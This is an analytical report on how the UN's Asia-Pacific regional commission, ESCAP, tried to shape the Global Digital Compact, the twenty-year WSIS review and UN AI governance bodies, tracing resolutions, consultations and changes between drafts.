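# How ESCAP carried Asia-Pacific views into the Global Digital Compact, the WSIS review and UN work on AI

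## What is ESCAP, and what gives it a say in UN digital policy?

The Economic and Social Commission for Asia and the Pacific (ESCAP) is the United Nations' body for economic and social development in the region. The UN founded it in 1947, and its headquarters are in Bangkok. The UN's four other regional commissions cover Africa, Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean, and Western Asia. According to ReliefWeb's *UN Economic and Social Commission for Asia and the Pacific*, ESCAP has 53 member States and 9 associate members, most of them territories and self-governing islands such as Guam and Niue. UN-Energy's *United Nations Economic and Social Commission for Asia and the Pacific* places 58 of these 62 governments inside the region, which runs from Turkey to Kiribati and from Russia to New Zealand. The other four are France, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States.

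Between 2023 and 2026 the UN negotiated a Global Digital Compact, reviewed twenty years of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), and set up its first bodies on AI governance. ESCAP had no vote in any of this, but it has a say because the General Assembly extended an invitation to all five regional commissions in 2015, and because its staff can collect views at a yearly meeting of Asia-Pacific digital officials.

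### Governments, committee and staff

The name ESCAP refers to both a group of governments and the officials who work for them, and the difference matters whenever a paper is presented as the region's view.

The Commission itself is made up of governments. Under the rules they adopted in ESCAP's *Restructuring the conference structure of the Commission* (2015), they meet once a year, senior officials for three days and ministers for two, and pass resolutions. They can also create institutions, and in April 2026 they agreed to establish a digital solutions centre in Kazakhstan, as Diplomacy Beyond reported.

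The Commission's member governments also sit on committees under it, each with its own subject. One covers information and communications technology, science, technology and innovation. The 2015 rules gave every committee the task of considering "common regional positions as inputs to global processes". *A Conference Structure of the Commission Aligned With the 2030 Agenda* (2017) revised the Commission's structure but kept the technology committee, which ESCAP still describes as the region's "intergovernmental legislative forum" on digital connectivity.

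On paper, this committee is where a common Asia-Pacific position on a UN digital text would take shape. But it did not meet for four years between its fourth session, in August and September 2022, and its fifth, in September 2026. The whole negotiation of the Compact and the whole WSIS review took place in that gap. The 2015 rules allowed a ministerial conference on the same subject to replace a committee session, and ministers met in Astana in September 2024, where they adopted a declaration on digital inclusion.

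The secretariat is ESCAP's permanent staff, headed by Executive Secretary Armida Salsiah Alisjahbana. It does research, runs training, organises the meetings and drafts most of the papers. Those papers do not bind member States and do not necessarily reflect their views. Much of what reaches Geneva and New York under ESCAP's name comes from the secretariat.

### Three processes that others decide

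WSIS is the oldest of the three. The summit met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005, and governments sorted its commitments into eleven "action lines", numbered C1 to C11, such as infrastructure (C2), capacity-building (C4) and ethics (C10). Each year the Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD), a UN body of member States that meets in Geneva, reviews progress and reports to the Economic and Social Council. The General Assembly conducts the larger reviews. Its member States negotiated the text of the twenty-year review, known as WSIS+20, and adopted it in December 2025. Two ambassadors serving as co-facilitators led the drafting.

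Regional commissions have more openings here than anywhere else. They send written submissions to CSTD, hold regional consultations and appear at WSIS meetings. Digital Watch's *WSIS Regional Commissions meeting* summarises a session at which an ESCAP director presented the commission's digital programme. UN bodies also had a hearing with a co-facilitator late in the drafting. The transcript of 17 November 2025, published by ITU (2025), records a UNESCO official asking for a mention of UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI.

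The Global Digital Compact is an agreement on digital cooperation and AI. It forms part of the Pact for the Future, which the General Assembly adopted as resolution 79/1 in September 2024, according to ITU's *WSIS Process follow-up on the Summit of the Future Outcome Documents* (2025). Member States negotiated the Compact in New York. A regional commission could contribute in writing or take part in consultations, but it then depended on governments to raise its points in the negotiations.

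The UN's AI bodies came last. In October 2023 the Secretary-General formed a group of experts, the High-level Advisory Body on AI. Its final report, "Governing AI for Humanity", appeared in September 2024. That month governments agreed in the Compact to create an international scientific panel on AI, which assesses evidence, and a global dialogue on AI governance, where governments and others meet. The General Assembly settled the terms of both in August 2025. The experts could make recommendations, but member States decided what to create. Here too, a regional commission has its say through consultations and written contributions.

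### What the two resolutions ask for

ESCAP traces its role in WSIS to General Assembly resolution 70/125, published as *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2016), which closed the ten-year review in December 2015. In paragraph 68, the Assembly invited the regional commissions to keep implementing the action lines and to continue "their contribution to the reviews thereof, including through regional reviews".

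The invitation is one clause in a fourteen-page resolution, and the Assembly did not specify what a regional review should contain or who had to read it. In paragraph 67 it kept the annual WSIS reports on their usual route through CSTD. In paragraph 71 it called the high-level meeting of 2025, with input from "all stakeholders", a phrase that gives a regional commission no special rank. ESCAP's *Twenty years in the implementation of outcomes of the World Summit* (2024), a submission to CSTD, says the commission "is mandated by" the resolution, which is stronger than the Assembly's own verb, "invite".

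The firmer instructions come from ESCAP's own governments. On 19 May 2016 they adopted resolution 72/10, ESCAP's *Regional review of the implementation of the World Summit* (2016). After a first paragraph encouraging members to take note of earlier resolutions in their national plans, they addressed six requests to the Executive Secretary:

- Clause 2(a) gives priority to continued support for member States and others in carrying out the action lines.
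- Clause 2(b) calls for closer links between WSIS and the Sustainable Development Goals, but only within the secretariat's "existing mandate".
- Clause 2(c) concerns regional preparatory consultations. The secretariat is to keep holding them with international and regional organisations, "including through public-private partnerships and expert meetings".
- Clause 2(d) requires a regional review of the action lines as part of the technology committee's session, with a link to the global forums on the Summit.
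- Clause 2(e) makes the secretariat the coordinator of UN agencies and partners in the review and its follow-up.
- Clause 2(f) asks for a progress report to the Commission's seventy-fourth session, two years later.

Clauses 2(c) and 2(d) matter most for the later negotiations, but they require less than one might expect. The consultations need not produce a government position, and a meeting of experts and companies would satisfy the text. The required link is to "global forums", most obviously the annual WSIS Forum, which the General Assembly described as a platform for discussion and for sharing best practices. Participants do not negotiate resolutions there. In 72/10, governments never asked the secretariat to take an agreed regional view to New York.

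The one strength of clause 2(d) was that a review in the committee's session would have put WSIS before the body that can consider common positions and propose resolutions. The review went instead to the steering committee of ESCAP's main digital programme.

### The Asia-Pacific Information Superhighway

That programme is the Asia-Pacific Information Superhighway, which was originally about cables. The Commission backed it in resolution 71/10 in 2015 because it was concerned about the gap between well-connected and poorly connected countries. The master plan for 2019–2022 aimed to create a dense network of cross-border fibre that would lower the price of broadband. By the end of that phase, the programme had also become a forum for policy cooperation.

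The technology committee asked for a new plan in August 2020. A drafting group chaired by Maldives met twice in 2021, with 31 States taking part. The resulting plan, ESCAP's *Action Plan for Implementation of the Asia-Pacific Information Superhighway*, covers 2022 to 2026 and has 25 actions under three pillars. Nine are under "connectivity for all", including shared Internet exchange points and fibre laid along new roads and power lines. Ten are under "digital technologies and applications", which includes AI, e-government and digital finance. The other six are under "digital data" and include training on privacy and data protection.

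Most of the actions are studies, guidelines and workshops, and the tests of success are easy to pass. One target under the first action is that at least ten member States "indicate the importance of digital connectivity" and related matters in statements and reports. The programme matches every action to WSIS action lines, which lets the secretariat present all of it as WSIS implementation. The matching looks hasty in places, since six of the 25 actions carry the codes C13 or C15 but the WSIS list ends at C11.

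The steering committee supervises this work. Any interested member State may join, and governments may nominate academics or people from think tanks and non-profits to make up to a third of the members. The committee meets at least once a year. Three working groups, one per pillar, report to it. ESCAP's *Summary of the process for the development and main elements* (2022) lists Armenia and the United States as chairs of the first, India as chair of the second and the Republic of Korea as chair of the third. The secretariat drafts and circulates the consolidated annual report, the steering committee endorses it, and the chair sends it to the technology committee and from there to the Commission.

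This approval process is slow. The steering committee adopted the 2022–2026 plan at a three-hour online meeting on 25 November 2021, with officials from 29 member States present, according to ESCAP's *Outcome Report Fifth Session of the Asia-Pacific Information Superhighway Steering Committee* (2021). The technology committee took it up nine months later. The Commission's resolution on the plan, 79/10, followed in May 2023, in the plan's second year (ESCAP, 2024). The successor plan for 2027–2030 has followed the same route. A regional position that had to go through these steps would have trouble keeping up with a New York negotiation that produces a new draft every few weeks.

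Since at least 2019, the secretariat has held the WSIS regional review together with the steering committee's annual meeting. It did so in Jeju, Republic of Korea, in September 2024 and again in Phnom Penh in 2025. *His Excellency Secretary of State Keo Sothie Co-chaired the 9th Session* (2025), from Cambodia's Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications, describes the joint session there on 4 December. Combining the meetings is convenient because the same officials attend both, and it allows a review in years when the technology committee does not meet. But it places the review one level lower than governments ordered in 2016. The 2025 session also came twelve days before the General Assembly opened its final meeting on WSIS, far too late to shape the text.

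### One request on its way to New York

The Pacific islands' wish for a shared Internet exchange point shows how the route works. An exchange point lets networks pass traffic directly to one another. Without one, data sent between islands may travel through a distant country, which is slower and more expensive.

At the steering committee's meeting in Bangkok in August 2019, the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation, proposed a feasibility study, and Papua New Guinea, Samoa, Solomon Islands and Tonga agreed to take it further. The ESCAP secretariat's draft summary, *Third Session of the Asia-Pacific Information Superhighway Steering Committee* (2018; the year on the cover is a misprint), lists this first among the outcomes. Exchange points became action 6 of the 2022–2026 plan. In Jeju, five years after the Bangkok meeting, participants asked the secretariat to help the new Pacific exchange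 company find money and members.

The secretariat reported this to CSTD on 15 November 2024, in a submission that reduces the Jeju meeting to four requests: support for using AI and other frontier technologies, help for the poorest, landlocked and small island countries in carrying out the plan, the Pacific exchange, and an online platform to match businesses with suppliers of digital solutions. Digital financial inclusion is not among the four, although the Philippines used the meeting to reaffirm its commitment to it, according to the Philippine Embassy in Seoul's *Philippines Reaffirms Commitment to Digital Financial Inclusion at 8th Session* (2024). That omission may be fair, since a commitment is not a request. The submission also leaves out the governments' names. The 2019 summary named Samoa and Tonga, but the 2024 submission refers to "the participants", so a delegate in New York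 cannot tell from it which governments would defend a request.

All four requests are for help from the ESCAP secretariat, and none is directed at the WSIS review. The same submission also contains proposals for the review, such as updated targets, better indicators and closer links with the Compact. These appear under the heading for the organisation's own observations, and the staff do not attribute them to any government, though a hurried reader could easily mistake them for the region's demands.

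In Geneva, CSTD's secretariat had to draw one report out of the paper, other submissions from across the UN system and beyond, and records of regional consultations. One such record, UNCTAD's *WSIS+20* (2024), covers a 75-minute session in Astana and names Samoa's minister, who spoke about cybersecurity and the digital divide in small island States. The routine yearly report that the United Nations (2026) published in February 2026 shows how much material has to be condensed, since it draws on information from 32 entities. Every submission also carries a disclaimer that the views are the contributor's own.

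ESCAP has the least control over the last step. The co-facilitators wrote the first full text, ITU's *Zero Draft of the WSIS+20 Outcome Document* (2025), and did not have to follow CSTD's report, let alone one paper behind it. The revised draft that the United Nations (2025) circulated on 7 November opens in the name of the ministers and heads of delegation of all member states. Such a text would at most cover a Pacific exchange company implicitly, in a general sentence about connectivity, unless a Pacific delegation fought for more.

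The exchange itself fared better. The company registered in New Zealand in 2024, with Fiji, Samoa and New Zealand involved, and secured seed money for its 2025 operations, the secretariat told CSTD a year later in ESCAP's *Submissions from entities in the United Nations system*. The islands had asked ESCAP for practical help and got some, which did not require a mention in a General Assembly resolution.

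## What did Asia and the Pacific bring to the Global Digital Compact and the Summit of the Future?

There is no known public record of ESCAP holding a consultation on the Global Digital Compact in 2023 or 2024, either alone or with the UN Envoy on Technology, whose office gathered views for the compact. No written submission from ESCAP is known either, though it may have made one without publishing it. India and Germany hosted the official consultation for Asia. ESCAP's own meetings covered the same subjects, mostly in general terms, and the one that dealt most with digital policy took place less than three weeks before the Summit of the Future.

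### The consultation in New Delhi

The Asian consultation took place in New Delhi on 21 and 22 March 2023. The two host governments held it with the Envoy's office, according to Open Net (2023), a South Korean digital rights group that joined online. Kenya and Mexico had already hosted similar meetings for Africa and the Americas. The agenda, *Global Digital Compact* (2023), lists speakers from the Envoy's office, India, Germany and Sweden, but none from ESCAP.

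About 50 people from governments, companies, non-profits and universities took part in the consultation. They worked through eight sets of questions and typed comments on a shared online board. The organisers condensed these comments into the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact Asia Regional Consultation* (2023). The opening session covered digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems, such as digital identity and payments, on which other services can run. Participants wanted the Compact to promote standards that would protect privacy in these systems and avoid dependence on a single supplier. They also asked for a framework for moving data across borders, a collection of good practice on AI, and scholarships for researchers from poorer countries.

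These were ideas from individuals, and nobody negotiated them into a regional position. One comment on the board reads "Risk of Chinese standard setting campaign", which China is very unlikely to have accepted as the view of Asia. But the participants had a big advantage because Sweden and Rwanda, which were then in charge of the negotiations as co-facilitators, both sent representatives. Sweden's ambassador to the UN, Anna Karin Eneström, said she had taken notes and would carry them into the process.

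A regional commission could have organised something similar, as ECA, ESCAP's African counterpart, did in Cape Town on 4 and 5 July 2023. It brought together experts and others from more than 32 countries to work Africa's perspective into the Compact.

### ESCAP's meetings before the summer of 2024

The steering committee of the Asia-Pacific Information Superhighway met in Armenia in November 2023. This was a good time to contribute to the Compact, because a year of consultations was ending and drafting had not yet begun, but there is little sign that the committee discussed it. At a meeting of the regional commissions six months later, for which Digital Watch has a machine-made transcript, an ITU official recalled that ITU had taken part in Armenia and had invited winners of its 2023 WSIS prizes to show their projects. The official did not mention the Compact when describing the Armenia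 meeting. One passing remark is weak evidence, and the committee may have discussed more than the official mentioned.

ESCAP's annual Asia-Pacific Forum on Sustainable Development held a panel called "On the road to the 2024 Summit of the Future". The Forum met in Bangkok and online from 20 to 23 February 2024, with 44 member States and more than 1,000 participants. ESCAP's *Report on the Eleventh Asia-Pacific Forum on Sustainable Development* (2024) records that some government representatives called for digital solutions, better connectivity and technology transfer "as appropriate". Others raised debt, climate change, food and the reform of global finance. The report's passage on the Summit mentions the Pact for the Future but not the Global Digital Compact.

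The digital points appear only in the Chair's summary, which governments checked for factual errors but did not negotiate. They adopted the short report that precedes it, which mostly records who attended and what was on the agenda. The Forum intended both documents to inform the Summit. ECLAC's *Messages from the Regions* (2024) describes the Summit sessions at all five commissions' forums as "consultations". That is a generous description of the Bangkok session, where, by ESCAP's account, participants "were briefed" on the Summit and then gave their views.

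In the last week of April 2024 governments met for ESCAP's 80th session, and this time the theme was digital. The secretariat had prepared a study, *Leveraging Digital Innovation for Inclusive and Sustainable Development in Asia and the Pacific*. ESCAP's deputy head, Yang, in *Dialogue of the Executive Secretaries of the Regional Commissions*, later took these figures from it:

| Share of people in the region who use the Internet | Higher group | Lower group |
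|---|---|---|
| By place | 82% in urban areas | 47% in rural areas |
| By age | 97% of people aged 15–24 | 13% of people aged 75 and over |
| By sex | 67% of men | 61% of women |

On these averages, age and place matter far more than sex, although the average for women can hide much wider gaps in individual countries.

Governments adopted resolution 80/1 at the session. The headline of Business Today's *Countries resolve to leverage innovation promote digital inclusion for those furthest behind* (2024) summarises the outcome as a resolve to use innovation and include the people with least access. Rabab Fatima, the UN's High Representative for the poorest, landlocked and small island countries, asked donors and companies to help with technology transfer and financing. Business Today also cites an ESCAP report that least developed countries have received only 0.10 per cent of foreign direct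 investment in the digital sector.

All this came slightly too late for the first round of comments. Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact* records that the co-facilitators had presented a first full text of the Compact at the start of the month and accepted written input on it until 18 April. Governments could still raise the session's conclusions in later rounds.

### The Astana Declaration

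ESCAP told CSTD that its member governments decided in May 2023 to hold a ministerial conference on digital inclusion, in the same resolution that backed the Superhighway action plan. The conference took place in Astana from 3 to 5 September 2024, with 33 member States and over 1,000 participants, and included a side event on the WSIS review. Tiziana Bonapace, the director of ESCAP's digital division, said it was the first time countries in the region had committed to a blueprint for cooperation on digital inclusion.

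The problem they described was more about use than coverage. Mishra's UN News report, *Asia-Pacific nations commit to 'visionary blueprint' for inclusive digital world*, gives ESCAP's estimate that 96 per cent of the population live within reach of mobile broadband, but only around a third use the Internet in ways that improve their livelihoods. About 40 per cent lack basic digital skills.

In the Declaration, governments committed to narrowing the digital divide, building trust in digital services and improving access for women, older people and people in remote areas. They stressed secure and affordable access as a means of reducing poverty. They asked UN agencies to continue providing technical assistance, policy analysis and training. Mishra mentions AI as a subject of discussions alongside the conference, but not as one of the commitments.

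The most concrete part concerned Kazakhstan's proposal to host a Digital Solutions Centre under ESCAP, which ministers agreed only to consider. According to ESCAP, they first wanted an independent study of the centre's role, structure and financing, then a working group open to every member to review the study and recommend a way to share practical digital solutions. They also warned against duplicating the work of ESCAP's existing institutions. Bonapace had said in May that the conference was not meant "to create new things", and some governments evidently agreed. The centre was not approved until April 2026.

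### Too late to shape the Compact

By the time ministers met in Astana, the drafting of the Compact was nearly over. The zero draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) is dated 1 April, the first revision (2024) 15 May and the second revision (2024) 26 June. On 11 July the United Nations (2024) put a third revision under a silence procedure, in which a text is agreed unless a government objects before a deadline.

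No known change in the Compact traces back to Astana, although the text was not quite final in September. More than ten governments broke the silence procedure before the Summit, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024), and Russia submitted an amendment to the whole Pact at the opening. A minister coming home from Astana could therefore have told the delegation in New York to press a point. But the late bargaining was over disputed points, and hardly anyone disputes that more people should have affordable Internet access. If the two texts sound alike, the Compact may have influenced the Declaration, since the Compact's drafts had been circulating for five months when ministers adopted the Declaration.

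ESCAP's Executive Secretary had a chance to make the link in person when she addressed the Summit on the afternoon of 22 September, the day governments adopted the Compact. Her prepared text, *Plenary meeting of the Summit of the Future* (Alisjahbana, 2024), is mostly about population and growth. She said that the region has two-thirds of the world's people (the United Nations' *Summary of the work of the Economic and Social Commission* (2024) puts it at about 60 per cent) and nearly half of its economic activity. She argued that, because the median age is expected to reach 40.5 by 2050, countries should set up fair social security systems now and draw more on the work of women, older people and people with disabilities. She also said they needed to cut carbon emissions.

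She linked technology to ageing, saying that with fewer workers and lower savings, better living standards would depend more on technology. She called for "equitable access to new technology, including artificial intelligence", and described robust governance and universal connectivity as prerequisites. In her prepared remarks she mentioned neither the Compact nor the Astana Declaration.

### The sentence on regional commissions

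The Compact contains one sentence about bodies like ESCAP, though the zero draft had none. In that draft, the co-facilitators thanked all UN agencies for their work, naming ITU, UNCTAD, the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and UNESCO, and asked them to support the Compact. Six weeks later, the first revision added a sentence to the same paragraph recognising the role of the regional commissions and of UN country teams in "supporting regional and national stakeholders to advance digital transformation".

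The sentence hardly changed after that, while other parts of the text moved a good deal:

| Version | Regional commissions | Money for AI in developing countries | High-level review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 1 April | No mention | Fund with a target of $100 million | Every two years from the 80th session |
| First revision, 15 May | Paragraph 66 | Fund with an initial $100 million | In the 81st session |
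| Second revision, 26 June | Paragraph 67 | Fund, but no amount | In the 82nd session, frequency left open |
| Third revision, 11 July | Paragraph 68 | Only "innovative financing options" | In the 82nd session |
| Adopted text, 22 September | Paragraph 69 | Only financing options | In the 82nd session |

Somebody asked for the addition between 1 April and 15 May, but the drafts do not identify who. It could have been a government, one of the regional commissions or the co-facilitators. Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* notes that an earlier UN paper on the Compact had already envisaged action at national, regional and sectoral levels. Marco Llinás of ECLAC, the commission for Latin America and the Caribbean, welcomed the new sentence at the regional commissions' meeting on 30 May. The sentence did not come from the ministers' meeting in Astana, because it was in the draft almost four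 months earlier.

Governments recognised the commissions' regional work in the Compact but did not give them a new task, a budget or a part in the review. The general request for UN entities to support the Compact includes ESCAP, but only as one of dozens of entities.

### Shared priorities, uncertain influence

The region's priorities closely match the subjects covered in the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*. The Compact opens with a call for cooperation that "closes all digital divides between and within countries", and closing these divides is the first of its five objectives. Under that objective, governments promised better targets and measures for affordable connectivity, and the same section covers digital skills and digital public infrastructure. Another objective covers data, and the last covers AI, including the scientific panel and the global dialogue.

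None of that proves influence, because Africa and Latin America also wanted connectivity and skills, as did nearly every UN agency with a digital programme. To show that Asia-Pacific views changed the Compact, one would need a regional proposal, a later change in the draft that matches it, and some reason to think the proposal caused the change. That evidence is missing for the ESCAP meetings, mostly because their requests were too general to link to specific changes in the draft.

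It is more plausible that individual governments influenced the Compact. India chose to open the New Delhi consultation with digital public infrastructure, a field in which it had its own systems to show, and the subject has its own heading in the Compact. Any such influence would have been India's more than the region's, and India had other channels, including its 2023 G20 presidency.

Japan had more mixed results on data. "Data Free Flow with Trust" is a Japanese idea for letting data cross borders under agreed safeguards. The zero draft named the idea and committed governments to implementing it. The first revision dropped both the name and the commitment, and the second contained only a promise of consultations on how to help data move "with trust".

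The AI fund also shows that a priority with wide support in Asia and the Pacific could be weakened in New York, especially if others had to pay for it. Speakers at both the New Delhi consultation and ESCAP's 80th session had wanted more money for developing countries. The zero draft proposed a voluntary fund for AI and other new technologies, with a target of $100 million at its launch in 2025. By July, an invitation to the Secretary-General to develop financing options had replaced the fund.

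### A complaint about the process

Some of the region's Internet organisations thought that the drafters were not being open about their work. In the summer of 2024, 19 technical bodies signed a joint statement. One of them, DotAsia, which runs the .asia domain, published it as *Our concerns on the Global Digital Compact process & possible outcomes*. Six other signatories are also from Asia and the Pacific, including APNIC, which distributes Internet addresses in the region, and the bodies that run the Australian and New Zealand domains.

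They wrote that they had taken part in the consultations but remained unclear about how their views had contributed to the zero draft or its revisions. They objected to meetings at times and in formats that did not suit participants around the world. They also thought the Compact would create too many new UN initiatives, and wanted governments to instead strengthen the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting open to governments, companies, engineers and civil society.

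In April, before the complaint, the co-facilitators said they had tried to cover the issues identified over the previous year of informal consultations. This does not answer the complaint, because a list of topics does not show whose comments the drafters took up. It is unclear whether the co-facilitators or the UN ever replied directly.

On substance, the signatories got part of what they wanted. The third revision, which they had not seen when they wrote their statement, dropped the AI fund and replaced a firm promise of a new UN digital office with a request for a proposal. But its section on follow-up also weakened the language on the Internet Governance Forum. The Forum's "key role" became an "important role", and the invitation to set up a yearly discussion on the Compact became an invitation to consider one. The drafts explain neither change, which lends some support to the complaint.

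ESCAP's influence is hard to measure for the same reason. Without a public record of which comments led to which edits, even a successful regional proposal might be impossible to trace in the text.

### Since the Summit

ESCAP has since presented much of its existing work as a contribution to the Compact. Yang's slides for the General Assembly's economic committee put the Compact's name next to the Information Superhighway and a regional agreement on paperless trade, which both predate it, and next to training for women entrepreneurs. Alisjahbana (2025) told CSTD that ESCAP would work with its partners so that the WSIS review "fully supports the implementation of the Global Digital Compact".

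That July, the five UN Regional Commissions (2025) asked governments for more than paragraph 69 had given them. They wanted the outcome of the WSIS review to reaffirm their mandates as regional mechanisms for WSIS and to have them also support the Compact's objectives. Their request suggests that the Compact had not settled their role.

UN country teams, which are named in the same sentence of paragraph 69, have more specific results. In *Rewriting the Digital Playbook*, McLachlan-Karr, who directs the UN's development coordination in the region, describes a mission to Papua New Guinea in which 14 UN entities helped with digital policy, infrastructure planning and AI governance. The mission laid the groundwork for a $105 million programme with European Union funding. McLachlan-Karr credits a coalition of 21 UN entities and does not mention ESCAP by name.

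The region's next chance to influence the Compact is the high-level review in the General Assembly's 82nd session, which begins in September 2027. Under the July 2024 draft, preparations take place during the 81st session, which is now under way. Two co-facilitators are to lead talks on how the review will work, and the Secretary-General is to report on progress, drawing on contributions from governments and UN entities. The draft names CSTD, the Internet Governance Forum and the facilitators of the WSIS action lines among the participants, but not the regional commissions. ESCAP can still contribute to the progress report, and its governments can agree beforehand on what they want from the review. Their annual ESCAP session in spring 2027 should be the last before the 82nd session opens.

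## What did the region ask of the twenty-year WSIS review, and what did it get?

Samoa asked for help with cybersecurity and the digital divide. ESCAP's secretariat wanted better targets and a closer link between WSIS and the Compact, and all five regional commissions wanted a firm role in WSIS after 2025 and the money to carry it out. In resolution 80/173, which closed the review on 17 December 2025, governments confirmed the role but dropped the first draft's call for funding.

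The evidence is better here than for the Compact because the UN published written comments on the first draft as well as the later revisions. These documents show that the commissions' wording was added and that part of it was later removed.

### The consultation in Astana

ESCAP, CSTD and ITU held the review's open consultation for Asia and the Pacific on 4 September 2024, as a side event at the ministerial conference in Astana. It lasted 75 minutes and was one of five regional consultations. CSTD's secretariat was to use the results in a synthesis report, which CSTD would discuss in April 2025.

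UNCTAD's summary record lists twelve speakers besides the moderator. Only one, Samoa's communications minister Toelupe Poumulinuku Onesemo, represented a government in the region. Onesemo said that Internet access had grown with help from donors and UN agencies, but that infrastructure and skills still lagged in underserved communities. The minister added that small island States had trouble protecting their digital systems, and wanted future work to concentrate on the digital divide, cybersecurity and international cooperation.

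The organisers and their guests spoke for much of the remaining time. CSTD's chair, from the Gambia, spoke about affordability and the gap between women and men. A South African official who chaired ITU's working group on WSIS described her country's digital plans. Nur Sulyna Abdullah of ITU gave a history of WSIS and reported that Asia and the Pacific had supplied over 30 per cent of the entries in ITU's database of WSIS projects. UNCTAD's Angel Gonzalez Sanz raised data governance and the environmental harm from digital technology. Two Kazakh businessmen then presented prize-winning projects, an online insurance service for farmers and a certification system that had cut processing times from 6–12 months to 1–3 months.

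In the open discussion, the record names four people, none of them speaking for a government:

- Bocar Ba, who heads the Samena Telecommunications Council, an industry group, spoke about new ways to finance broadband.
- Tomoyoshi Koume of the UN Industrial Development Organization described its work on infrastructure and industry.
- Salma Abbasi of the eWorldwide Group warned that advances in AI were making it harder to protect children online.
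- Noelle Francesca de Guzman, a policy director, asked how newer participants, such as the domain name industry, could get a proper hearing in national processes and in WSIS.

The record contains no answer to de Guzman's question. The list of speakers follows the word "including", so others may have spoken too. But a drafter looking for the region's position would have found one minister's remarks and much praise for ITU.

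### The regional review in Jeju

The steering committee of the Asia-Pacific Information Superhighway held the WSIS regional review at its meeting in Jeju on 25 and 26 September 2024. The four requests that ESCAP passed on to CSTD concern frontier technologies, the Superhighway action plan, the Pacific Internet exchange and an online platform for matching businesses with providers of digital solutions. None concerns how WSIS should fit with the finished Compact, though officials could have discussed this, since the Summit of the Future had ended two days before they met.

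The request for a platform is the most detailed. Participants suggested it could be part of the centre Kazakhstan had proposed, and pointed to three models: a repository of digital public infrastructure from India's G20 presidency, Singapore's Open Innovation Platform, and a technology supply-chain platform in the Chinese province of Hubei.

ESCAP's account covers the review of the action lines in one sentence and reports no findings. If officials judged which action lines were working in the region, CSTD did not learn their conclusions from this paper.

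### What ESCAP told CSTD

The same submission, dated 15 November 2024, addresses the review more directly in the parts that give the secretariat's own views. Tiziana Bonapace, who answered CSTD's questionnaire for ESCAP, called Asia and the Pacific the most digitally divided region in the world. She repeated the estimates ESCAP had used in Astana, that 96 per cent of people are within reach of mobile broadband but only a third use the Internet productively. About four in five people in urban areas use the Internet, compared with 52 per cent in rural areas.

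The figures strongly support shifting attention from coverage to productive use. Only 4 per cent of the population is out of reach of a network. Roughly 63 per cent is within reach of one but does not use the Internet productively, and new masts alone would do little for them. The submission weakens this case by not defining "productively".

The claim that Asia and the Pacific is the most divided region is harder to accept, because Bonapace gave no figures for other regions. Her figures put the region's urban-rural gap at about 28 percentage points, close to the global gap of about 27 that governments cited in resolution 80/173, though the global figure is for a later year. ESCAP's study for its 80th session implies a wider regional gap of 35 points.

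Bonapace mainly asked for better measurement. She wanted the review to update the WSIS targets, add new ones where needed, and develop indicators of what digital technology contributes to the Sustainable Development Goals. Developing countries would need help to collect the data. She also called for stronger links between WSIS and the Compact to avoid separate work on the same problems, but did not propose a mechanism.

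ESCAP's Executive Secretary added little to this in 2025. In April, she told CSTD by recorded video that the Astana consultation had provided "valuable insights into regional progress and challenges", but did not say what they were (Alisjahbana, 2025, *Progress made in the implementation of and follow-up to the outcomes*). She recommended incentives for private investment and more regional cooperation through the Superhighway plan.

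In July she spoke at the WSIS+20 High-Level Event in Geneva. According to a later ESCAP submission, she credited progress to political commitment in the region, international support for countries writing rules for AI and similar technologies, and cooperation among governments, companies and others. As far as the published accounts show, neither speech included a proposal for the text that governments were about to negotiate.

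### The joint papers and two false quotations

The five regional commissions made the specific proposals together in two papers dated 31 July 2025, responding to the Elements Paper, an outline that came before the first full draft. The ambassadors of Albania and Kenya, Suela Janina and Ekitela Lokaale, co-facilitated the review.

In the first paper, the UN Regional Commissions asked governments to reaffirm the commissions' mandates to follow up on WSIS and support the Compact. They wanted recognition for bringing governments together, encouragement to monitor national and regional digital strategies, and "adequate resources". In the second, they complained that "regional mechanisms are underrepresented" and asked for structured regional reviews under their auspices after 2025. They also wanted a bigger role in collecting data, a shared road map for WSIS and the Compact, more attention to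 small businesses, and recognition as "key custodians" of the regional Internet governance forums.

ESCAP features little in these papers. The examples of ministerial conferences, policy schools and digital indices come from Africa, Latin America and the Arab region. The commissions mention the Superhighway, ESCAP's technology committee and its work with Pacific and South Asian organisations. They do not mention the Astana Declaration, which was less than a year old and the only relevant text Asia-Pacific ministers had agreed.

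The first paper also has a serious error. To show that they already had a mandate, the commissions listed "verbatim" quotations from General Assembly resolutions, and both quotations from resolution 70/125 are false:

| Paragraph | What the commissions quoted | What the resolution contains |
|---|---|---|
| 67 | Encouragement to play "a facilitative role" in WSIS at the regional level | A call for annual reports through CSTD, with no mention of the commissions |
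| 68 | A call to strengthen their "platforms for regional follow-up" and contribute to global reviews | An invitation to continue their work on the action lines and contribute to reviews, "including through regional reviews" |

Neither quoted sentence appears anywhere else in the resolution. Their grammar is also a reason to doubt them, because they begin with "Encourages" and "Calls upon", while the UN General Assembly text shows that the ministers wrote in the first person in 2015 ("we invite").

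The commissions had a real mandate despite the error, but they missed a good argument for continuing regional reviews. The actual paragraph 68 includes the phrase "regional reviews", which their version leaves out.

### From the first draft to the resolution

Despite the false quotations, the commissions at first got most of what they wanted. The co-facilitators issued the zero draft on 29 August, four weeks after the joint papers, according to CADE's *Zero Draft of WSIS+20 outcome document made available* (2025). In ITU's copy, paragraph 124 repeats almost word for word the commissions' request in the first joint paper for adequate resources to "scale up technical assistance, capacity-building, and partnerships".

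The co-facilitators most likely took the wording from the joint paper. A match this long is unlikely to be chance. Both texts could have drawn on an earlier one, but the commissions had just complained that the Elements Paper contained little on regional mechanisms.

Much of it did not last:

| Request | Zero draft, 29 August 2025 | Resolution 80/173 |
|---|---|---|
| Mandates for WSIS follow-up | Reaffirmed | Reaffirmed in paragraph 108 |
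| Role in carrying out the Compact | Included | No mention |
| Regional reviews after 2025 | Encouragement to "review implementation" in their regions | "Follow-up", but no mention of reviews |
| Role in measurement | No mention | No mention |
| Adequate resources | Included | No mention |

The cuts all came in the first revision, which the United Nations circulated on 7 November. The paragraph did not change in the second revision, which the United Nations (2025) issued on 3 December, or in the UN General Assembly draft of 11 December. The adopted text differs only in minor points of style.

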